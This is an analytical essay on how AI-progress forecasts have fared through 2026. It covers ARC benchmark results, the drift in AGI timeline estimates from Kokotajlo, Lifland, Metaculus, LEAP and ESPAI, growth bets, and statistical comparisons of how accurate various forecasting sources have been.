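Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, a rule might turn the largest shape red and leave everything else unchanged. Most people find the puzzles easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should help very little.

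Language models did badly on ARC for years, but in December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet's group released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The o3 that OpenAI sold to the public scored only 3% on it (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*).

A sceptic can fairly say the drop shows how little the first score meant, though the two versions of o3 were different models. The best score on the second test then rose to about 54% by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. A third version of ARC uses unfamiliar games instead of grids.

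This pattern makes it hard to grade the sceptics' claim that benchmarks overstate general ability. If a new test replaces each one that AI passes, there will always be a test on which it does badly, and no result can prove the claim wrong. A sceptic who wanted to make a testable prediction would have to name a test and a year in which AI will still fail it. The post about o3's score came close to doing this. Its author argued that passing ARC-AGI-2 would not make a system AGI but that failing it would rule AGI out, and suspected that at least one prominent deadline for AGI would pass before AI solved the test, as Musk's did.

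Tests can also miss strange failures. In a discussion of the same post, a user described asking OpenAI's o4-mini to think of a word for a game of hangman. When the user guessed B, the model answered that the letter was not in the word, which turned out to be "butterfly". The model probably had nowhere to keep a secret word between turns, and so chose one only at the end. Software around the model can fix this limitation, and the failure doesn't show that the model reasons poorly.

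Epoch AI makes a more serious version of the sceptics' point about RE-Bench, on which AI has beaten the reference solutions of human experts. The benchmark's tasks give clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Good scores therefore do not show that companies can automate the research. Ege Erdil has similar doubts, but he expects human-level AI to be decades away, which is too distant to test. Mitchell does not appear to have given a dated forecast.

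### Slow effects on society

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. They argue that organisations have to change how they work before an invention has much effect, so AI's abilities can grow quickly while the economy changes slowly.

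The view therefore does not depend on AI being weak. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some took this as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these people had probably misunderstood it. That reply is consistent with their view, and by the same reasoning the mathematical results of 2026 are not evidence against it.

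Their emphasis has shifted since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. They place many AI chief executives high on the first axis and low on the second, and want more people to be high on both. They now call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

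Most of the evidence up to December 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Most US businesses still did not use AI, and few jobs had disappeared, even though AI had become very good at mathematics. The main evidence against them is AI revenue, which grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. But nobody can calculate the error in their forecast, because they gave no figure for adoption or growth by any year, and "slow" could describe almost any outcome short of explosive economic growth.

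*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August on whether US output per head, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and the investor Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Output has to exceed its previous peak by 15%, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. At 15% a year, incomes would double in five years, compared with 35 years at a more ordinary 2%.

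MacAskill's side needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even on average, so its members could consider explosive growth unlikely and still think the bet worthwhile. They should perhaps want a higher chance than that, because an extra dollar would probably be worth less to them if explosive growth had made the world much richer. Moll's side should be at least 80% sure of winning.

The writer Freddie deBoer chose an earlier deadline, 14 February 2029, and much wider limits. *zeshen's Shortform* lists his conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and the economy must be no more than 30% smaller or 35% larger than in February 2026. Growth of 10% a year for three years would still fall within that range.

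DeBoer also requires that no occupational category in the official statistics lose half its jobs. Some categories are tiny, so he could lose the bet because one small occupation collapses, even if he was right that the economy as a whole would stay within normal bounds. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thinks this condition might have been rash. Leaving it aside, he gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning.

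## Moving dates for human-level AI

DeBoer's bet ends in February 2029, but most forecasts of human-level AI are for later dates, so nobody can score them yet. Forecasters have revised these dates often since 2022, and the revisions can help us judge the forecasts now. If someone keeps moving a date in the same direction, the current date may move that way too.

### What each date refers to

Forecasters mean quite different things by human-level AI.

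| Milestone | Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher or engineer | Aschenbrenner | Do that person's job | No |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Code so well that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
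| Weak AGI | Metaculus | Pass several tests that a typical college graduate would find easy | No |
| Full AGI | Metaculus | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | Yes |
| AGI | LEAP | In every desk job, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on 90% of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | ESPAI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes |
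| Full automation of labour | ESPAI | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Yes |

Some of these conditions could delay a milestone even after AI has the required abilities. For Metaculus's weak AGI, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An AI might be able to meet these requirements for some time before anyone tests it. For LEAP's AGI, more than half the panellists must agree that it exists, so the forecast date includes the time it takes to persuade them.

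ESPAI provides the best evidence of how much wording matters. In 2023 its combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The gap between the two dates was 69 years, down from 104 in the 2022 survey, even though occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents expected full automation later than HLMI. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when four jobs would be automated and name another that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when companies would adopt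 the machines, although the question was about when full automation would be feasible.

They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), well ahead of healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). This looks like a poor choice after the mathematical results of 2026. It also fits Christiano's remark that people overestimate how hard their own field is for a machine.

### Differences that wording cannot explain

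Among forecasters who expect human-level AI soon, the choice of milestone makes much less difference. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for an automated coder and for TED-AI were about a year apart, and Eli Lifland's were about three years apart. Both expect AI to speed up its own development, which shortens the time between milestones. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that after a superhuman coder arrives, human researchers alone would probably need about four more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. With AI making algorithms improve five times as fast, the same work would take about ten months.

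The largest disagreement between sources goes beyond their definitions. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. At about the same time, Kokotajlo expected TED-AI around mid-2029 and Lifland around mid-2033. LEAP's standard is in most respects lower than TED-AI's, since AI has to beat a very good professional instead of matching the top experts, so by definition alone LEAP's date should be earlier. LEAP's requirement of a majority vote could account for a few years of the gap, but hardly all of it.

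LEAP's date of 2050 is also earlier than its overall median would be, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If AGI does arrive this century, Forecasting Research Institute figures give a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when this conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is around 2057. This date is approximate, because the medians for separate questions may come from different people. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

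### The dates since 2022

The table lists selected median dates by the year in which forecasters gave them. The exception is Aschenbrenner's date, which he did not call a median. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, AGI means TED-AI or something close to it.

| Milestone and forecaster | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, ESPAI | 2060 | 2047 | | | |
| Full automation of labour, ESPAI | 2164 | 2116 | | | |
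| Weak AGI, Metaculus | October 2042 | January 2026 | | | September 2027 |
| Full AGI, Metaculus | | | | | April 2033, then November 2030 |
| AGI, LEAP experts | | | | | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AGI, Kokotajlo | 2029, then 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027, then 2030 | December 2030, then about mid-2029 |
| AGI, Lifland | 2050 | | 2038, then 2032 | 2031, then 2035 | January 2035, then about mid-2033 |
| AI researcher or engineer, Aschenbrenner | | | 2027 | | |

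Lifland collected his own and Kokotajlo's past dates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The older dates are rough. In 2018, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland guesses from this that Kokotajlo's median was around 2070. Some of the later dates are for slightly different milestones, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

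Lifland wrote the post because several newspapers had misreported how far the dates had moved. They compared 2027, which had been the team's single most likely year, with a new median, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's settings. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later.

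Kokotajlo lengthened his dates in February 2025 because he was convinced by an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He thought that slower gains from larger training runs had probably influenced him too. Lifland lengthened his in July in response to corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools could slow developers down. In December the team released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because the team expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

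The team reversed direction in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the shift came from new measurements of METR's time horizons and part from a change of judgement. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which alone brings the date forward by about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

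The dates hardly changed over the summer. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in August because three ways of estimating the date of an automated coder gave him nearly the same answer. In November, a METR report on Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November when they ran it less than three months earlier. They now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. METR's finding also contradicted the smaller speed-up estimates that had helped push the dates later in December 2025.

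### Why good forecasts should not drift

A forecaster who can predict which way she will change her mind should change it now. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do every desk job by the end of 2030. Over the next year she will see either strong results, which would raise her forecast to 60%, or weak ones, which would lower it to 15%. Her current forecast should equal the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

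⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15% = 30%

So 30% makes sense only if she thinks weak results are twice as likely as strong ones. If she thinks they are equally likely, her forecast should already be the average, 37.5%. She can still expect to revise it, but the possible rises and falls have to balance.

The median forecast date for an event should tend to move later as long as the event has not happened. If an event has a 7% chance of happening each year, however long people have waited, its median date is always nearly ten years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without the event. This does not mean the earlier forecast was mistaken, because that forecast included some chance that the event would have happened by then. AGI dates should therefore move modestly later in an ordinary year without AGI, and a series that keeps moving earlier needs more explanation.

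Even a long run of revisions toward earlier dates cannot prove that a forecaster is biased. If she gives a 30% chance that AI will learn to do every desk job by 2030, and it does, her probability has to rise to 100%, and most of her revisions will be upward. If she is unbiased, this should happen on 30% of the questions to which she gives 30%. Over many unrelated questions, we could check whether it happens more often. But there is only one history of AI, and all these forecasters are watching it, so several series of forecasts that move together are not much stronger evidence than one.

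### Slow updates

Lifland's dates up to April 2025 look most like under-reaction. He moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. His own account is better evidence than this pattern. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards them, and in July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU.

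ESPAI's date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although language models improved greatly in those years. In the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. This suggests that researchers had paid too little attention to earlier progress and revised their forecasts after ChatGPT came out.

However, the same respondents changed their nearer forecasts much less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 tasks they moved later. Even for a task expected in ten years, one year is only a tenth of the wait, while the 13-year shift for HLMI cut a wait of nearly forty years by about a third. Much of the change in the HLMI date must therefore have come from a different view of the distant future, and respondents may have moved it too far. The surveys to 2023 cannot show whether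 they did, but several of the milestones discussed above, especially in mathematics, arrived far ahead of ESPAI's dates, which makes it more likely that respondents still hadn't moved enough.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have made the same mistake over much shorter periods. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did better than its author, Greenblatt, expected. He raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat those too. A single surprise would mean little, since some models will always be better than average, but this was a repeated one. After GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt had extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and forecast 80% success on month-long tasks about four years later. That was reasonable after a period of slower progress, but models released over the following months improved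 faster.

LEAP's experts gave their 2050 date for AGI in a single survey, so it is too early to tell whether they are under-reacting. They did rate twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters ended about where the experts had begun, as one would expect if they had been slower to notice the same progress. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one.

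### Overshooting and reversals

Metaculus's forecast date for weak AGI is the one most likely to show over-reaction. The date was 2050 in early 2020. The Decoder reported that it was October 2042 by around 2022 and January 2026 about a year later, a shift of almost 17 years. In mid-2026 the question was still open, and the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, 20 months later than the January 2026 forecast.

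Most of the large move was probably justified. If weak AGI arrives in 2027, the forecast of 2042 will have been 15 years too late and the forecast of January 2026 less than two years too early. The remaining error may also have less to do with AI's general ability than with the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge*, because companies have little reason to train a chatbot to explore every room in it.

In the 2026 readings, the median date for the full AGI question has only moved earlier. Copies stored by Longterm Wiki show a median of April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 on 15 March. By the middle of the year it was 8 November 2030, 29 months earlier than in February, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Many users return to a question only occasionally, so the median could keep moving for weeks after the news that caused the change. If so, someone who watched the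 question closely could have predicted part of the move, which is a mild kind of under-reaction.

Kokotajlo's dates are harder to classify. He kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, pushed it back by about three and a half years within a year, and then started to move it earlier again. He had a reason for each revision, but a forecaster who reverses such a large change within months has probably given some of the evidence too much weight. He and Lifland now appear to have overweighted the slower progress of 2025 and METR's trial of coding tools. Someone who had kept the 2027 date throughout would have had less to correct by November 2026, though that may have been luck.

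The November revision could be an over-reaction in the opposite direction. Suppose the team had fully trusted its model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and that METR's evidence was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real than if it was not. The chance of a real speed-up would then have risen to only about 29%:

0.04 × 10 / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The team had good reason to blame the model, since a result that a model nearly ruled out is also evidence against the model. It is therefore odd that one of the team's methods keeps the same model and discards the simulations that do not match METR's result. This method relies on a small group of extreme simulations and gives a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, earlier than the team's simpler extrapolations, which run from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the other methods also start from METR's estimate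 or from Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Kokotajlo had become more confident because of a similar agreement in August, shortly before the surprise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions were "people fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace. But he also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems easier to defend than the team's forecast, because so much of the new evidence comes from one company.

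The most sceptical forecasts may have moved too. Ege Erdil, who had argued that human-level AI was decades away, now has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Observers who trusted them equally should favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one if this happens, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to one if it doesn't. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

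## Who was most accurate across all the milestones

Nobody can score Erdil's or Kokotajlo's forecasts of human-level AI yet, but several people have graded forecasting sources as a whole on milestones with known outcomes. Their verdicts range from "just right" to a finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, depending on which questions they chose and when they graded the forecasts.

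### Todd's ranking

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with outcomes over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders expected too much, and Todd thinks they overestimated progress only a little. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months happened within six to 18 months.

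That rule is less favourable to the leaders than it sounds, because a milestone that takes eighteen months instead of six is only a year late but takes three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something they promised in three years could take nine.

Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, which he joined as a forecaster in August 2025. The table shows his own forecasts, which he considers better than most.

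| Question | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Over 3 hours in the spring |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Over $100 billion by July |

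Todd counts the two benchmark forecasts as misses because both were much too slow, and says the others were within his ranges. He had also expected AI to take 64 months, until 2030, to score 97% on FrontierMath. It came within three points of that score in 13 months, so progress was about five times as fast as he expected.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. He now argues that while scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

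Todd's worst forecast was a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He says AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. The median LEAP expert had given 10%, so on the biggest surprise of the period Todd was slightly less accurate than the experts who he thinks underestimated the pace of progress.

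Most of the large misses in Todd's comparison are about mathematics and coding, where AI advanced fastest. Todd notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The same forecasters would have looked much more accurate if the list had included as many questions about the economy as about benchmarks.

Revenue supports his general point, but less strongly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The total will likely be about $151 billion, which would make their forecast too low by a factor of 1.7. Todd's forecast of $225 billion would be too high by a factor of 1.5 if it covers only those two companies.

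His ranking of experts above superforecasters doesn't hold throughout LEAP either. In 2026 the median superforecaster predicted a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year than the median expert did. The median superforecaster also predicted earlier dates for an eight-hour horizon and for AGI. The XPT in 2022 is better evidence that superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did.

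Company leaders look much worse when someone else picks the questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions, and by September it listed one success among five settled forecasts. Three of the four failures came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

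A hit-or-miss count treats all three alike, although they missed by very different amounts. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's own code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If one company is enough to meet Amodei's forecast, it came true about nine months late, which fits Todd's description. Musk's still hasn't come true. Widely publicised predictions also tend to be extreme, so a list of them probably overstates how wrong the same people usually are.

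### AI 2027's grades

The AI 2027 team graded its own scenario with a pace multiplier, which compares the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so its valuation grew at a third of the predicted pace.

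In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at about 65%. It sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories, graded each category and combined the grades, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, in four categories of two, were at half pace. The average prediction would be at 73%, but the average category would be at only 60%:

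(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 ≈ 0.73

(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60

The team prefers the lower figure because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much there will be. This is a good reason, since grading compute-counting forecasts on inputs alone would test only the easier part of them.

The choice changes the projected date by 11 months. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, this would take 36 months and happen in April 2028. At 84%, it would take 25 months and happen in May 2027.

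By August the team had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Todd cites that range in calling AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. Some of the increase could come from the team dropping predictions whose dates were long past, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. A delay lowers the pace multiplier more for early predictions. Being four months late on a two-month forecast gives 33%, while the same delay on a two-year forecast gives 86%. But the team also dropped some predictions about computing power, which had been doing well, so the net effect is unclear.

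Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace in February, but some were easy. The AI Futures Project concedes that its account of how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when it published the scenario. The scenario was wrong about how far the leading company would be ahead of its American rivals. It predicted three to nine months, and the team now estimates zero to two.

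Even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Todd points out that it had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A pace below 100% of the scenario's is partly what its creators expected, since their median forecasts were later than 2027.

### Reviews of "Situational Awareness"

The AI model Claude did most of the work in *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), the broadest review of Aschenbrenner's essay. Claude checked the essay's main claims against evidence from March 2026, and Google's Gemini then criticised the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts and decided how to present the findings.

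According to the review, investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, benchmark scores were roughly level with them, and revenue and the government's response were behind. The review also describes AI as able to use tools about as well as he expected but not yet a drop-in colleague. Harris said AGI by 2027 had "looked implausible six months ago", but better coding models had since made it more credible.

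Readers disputed two of these verdicts, on revenue and on China. Harris compared the predicted $100 billion in revenue with a best figure of $60 billion. One reader replied that Anthropic's revenue was really about $20 billion, while another thought that missing by less than a factor of two was rather good with months still to go. Harris originally said little about China, but added a section after a reader objected that an arms race was central to Aschenbrenner's essay and that there was no sign of one. Harris concluded there that competition had intensified as Aschenbrenner predicted. Another reader answered that the Chinese government was holding back its own AI companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips.

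One reader then built a scorecard, which by the essay's second anniversary had eight verdicts:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI's abilities, the growth of effective compute, investment |
| Wrong | Open models fall behind |
| Open | AGI by 2027, a government AGI project |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion, superintelligence |

The scorecard and Harris's review mostly agree on the facts but differ on how to judge unfinished forecasts. Harris marks the government's response as behind schedule, whereas the scorecard leaves the project open until its deadline. Harris counts revenue against Aschenbrenner, while the scorecard's maker describes it as behind but gives no verdict. Harris treats the success of open models as one error in a mostly correct account of China. The scorecard lists it as the only outright failure, although its maker wondered in the discussion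 whether "wrong" was too strong.

Aschenbrenner is right on three out of four, or on track for three out of eight, depending on what is counted. None of the three is finished, so neither fraction is an accuracy rate. The agreement between the two reviews is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be, because the scorecard's maker also used Claude for much of the research.

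### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus's general record covers many more questions. In 2023 its staff examined 152 resolved AI questions, partly to answer a claim that the site did little better than chance on them. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50% and an average of 0.33 for random probabilities. The site's weighted model did better, at 0.182. On the other 88 questions, which asked for a number or a date, the Community Prediction scored 0.096 on a similar measure, against 0.172 for treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely.

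The score of 0.207 is worse than the site's average of about 0.13 across all subjects, but the questions may have been harder. A forecaster whose probability *p* is exactly right has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for a toss-up and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, so even a perfect forecaster scores badly on a list of toss-ups. When Metaculus simulated its 64 questions assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

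The simulation shows that the score is compatible with good forecasting, but that 64 questions are too few to establish that the forecasting was good. Metaculus also simulated the questions as resolving independently. The outcomes of real AI questions often share a cause, so luck can move the score more than it did in the simulation.

An average score doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for that bias in 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value. These errors cancelled out across all 69 questions, leaving no sign of overall bias.

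Metaculus users made opposite errors on different kinds of question, which could make it look as if they had expected the right amount of progress. Prieto doubts that some of the questions were relevant to AI. The questions on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

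About 70% of the forecasts scored better than one that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. Still, their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Neither a shorter horizon nor a larger crowd made a detectable difference to accuracy.

### The XPT's 38 questions

In the XPT, experts were much more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but not overall. The Forecasting Research Institute found that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

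The climate questions help explain why the experts' advantage disappeared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

As a group, the experts expected faster technical progress in both AI and green technology than the superforecasters did. This helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate, while the superforecasters' caution had the opposite effect. Some of the experts' success on AI may have come from general optimism about technology. Anyone who judged the two groups only on AI would mistake part of this difference in outlook for a difference in skill.

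The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views about distant risks deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how much risk they expected by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions more generally that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

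A stronger test is due in 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. An observer who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he doesn't.

### How one advance decides many questions

A forecaster who expected developers to train models to reason at length, or who guessed that something similar would happen, would have looked accurate on questions about mathematics, coding and science alike.

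A forecaster can therefore top a ranking by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for AI forecasters, using questions about US politics in 2025. A forecaster in 2023 could pick a winner for the 2024 presidential election and answer every other question as if that candidate had won. If the pick has a 50% chance of being right, this strategy gives a far better chance of first place than giving honest probabilities.

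The same thing can happen with AI milestones. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major advance in training. Each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of arriving on time if the advance comes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. An honest forecaster gives each milestone 50%, and a gambler gives each one 90%. The table shows their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Advance comes | No advance | Average |
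|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50% on everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler, 90% on everything | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler is the worse forecaster on average but wins easily whenever the advance comes. Someone with good reasons to expect the advance would also have entered 90%, so ten correct answers don't show whether a forecaster had good reasons or was gambling. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 each described one scenario in detail, so their successes could also reflect either. Their published reasoning helps somewhat, because readers can check whether progress came from the causes they predicted.

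Statisticians can estimate how many unrelated questions would carry as much information as a set of related ones:

n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *ρ* is the correlation between a forecaster's errors on any two of them, and *n** is the equivalent number of unrelated questions. Nobody has measured *ρ* for AI milestones, but 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for questions about language models. Twenty milestones would then be equivalent to about 1.9 unrelated questions, and a thousand to about two.

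The XPT's four best-known AI questions show what this does to a comparison. On MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and olympiad gold, the experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to one in the experts' favour. At a correlation of 0.5, however, four questions are worth only 1.6, and scaling the evidence down in proportion gives

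65^(1.6 / 4) ≈ 5

With a correlation of 0.8, the odds fall to about three to one. That is still a good reason to prefer the experts on this kind of question, but it is not enough to rank half a dozen sources whose forecasts differ much less.

### Which questions, and when

People who write questions after the events tend to choose events that made the news. Paleka and colleagues warn that news reports are biased towards things that happened and rarely mention unsurprising things that didn't. They found a related problem in existing sets of forecasting questions: at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and 10% in another, were trivial for anyone who knew that the answer was already available. For example, if a question asks whether a war will start before 2036 and the answer is already known in 2024, it must be yes.

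A retrospective on AI has the same weakness if its author starts from the year's biggest surprises. LEAP and the XPT are better evidence in this respect because their organisers fixed the questions in advance.

The date of the grading matters as much. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written the year after ChatGPT's release, reviewed forecasts for 32 milestones by the 352 researchers who answered the 2016 edition of ESPAI, and judged the overall result "just right". A review in autumn 2025 might have found the AI 2027 team much too fast, since coding scores were behind its forecast and its members were moving their dates later. Todd wrote a year after that, at the end of an extraordinary few months for mathematics.

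His comparison also mixes forecasts made at different times. His benchmark forecasts date from 2025, while LEAP panellists answered the question about time horizons in spring 2026, with little more than eight months left. AI 2027 deserves extra credit wherever it did as well as people who answered a year later.

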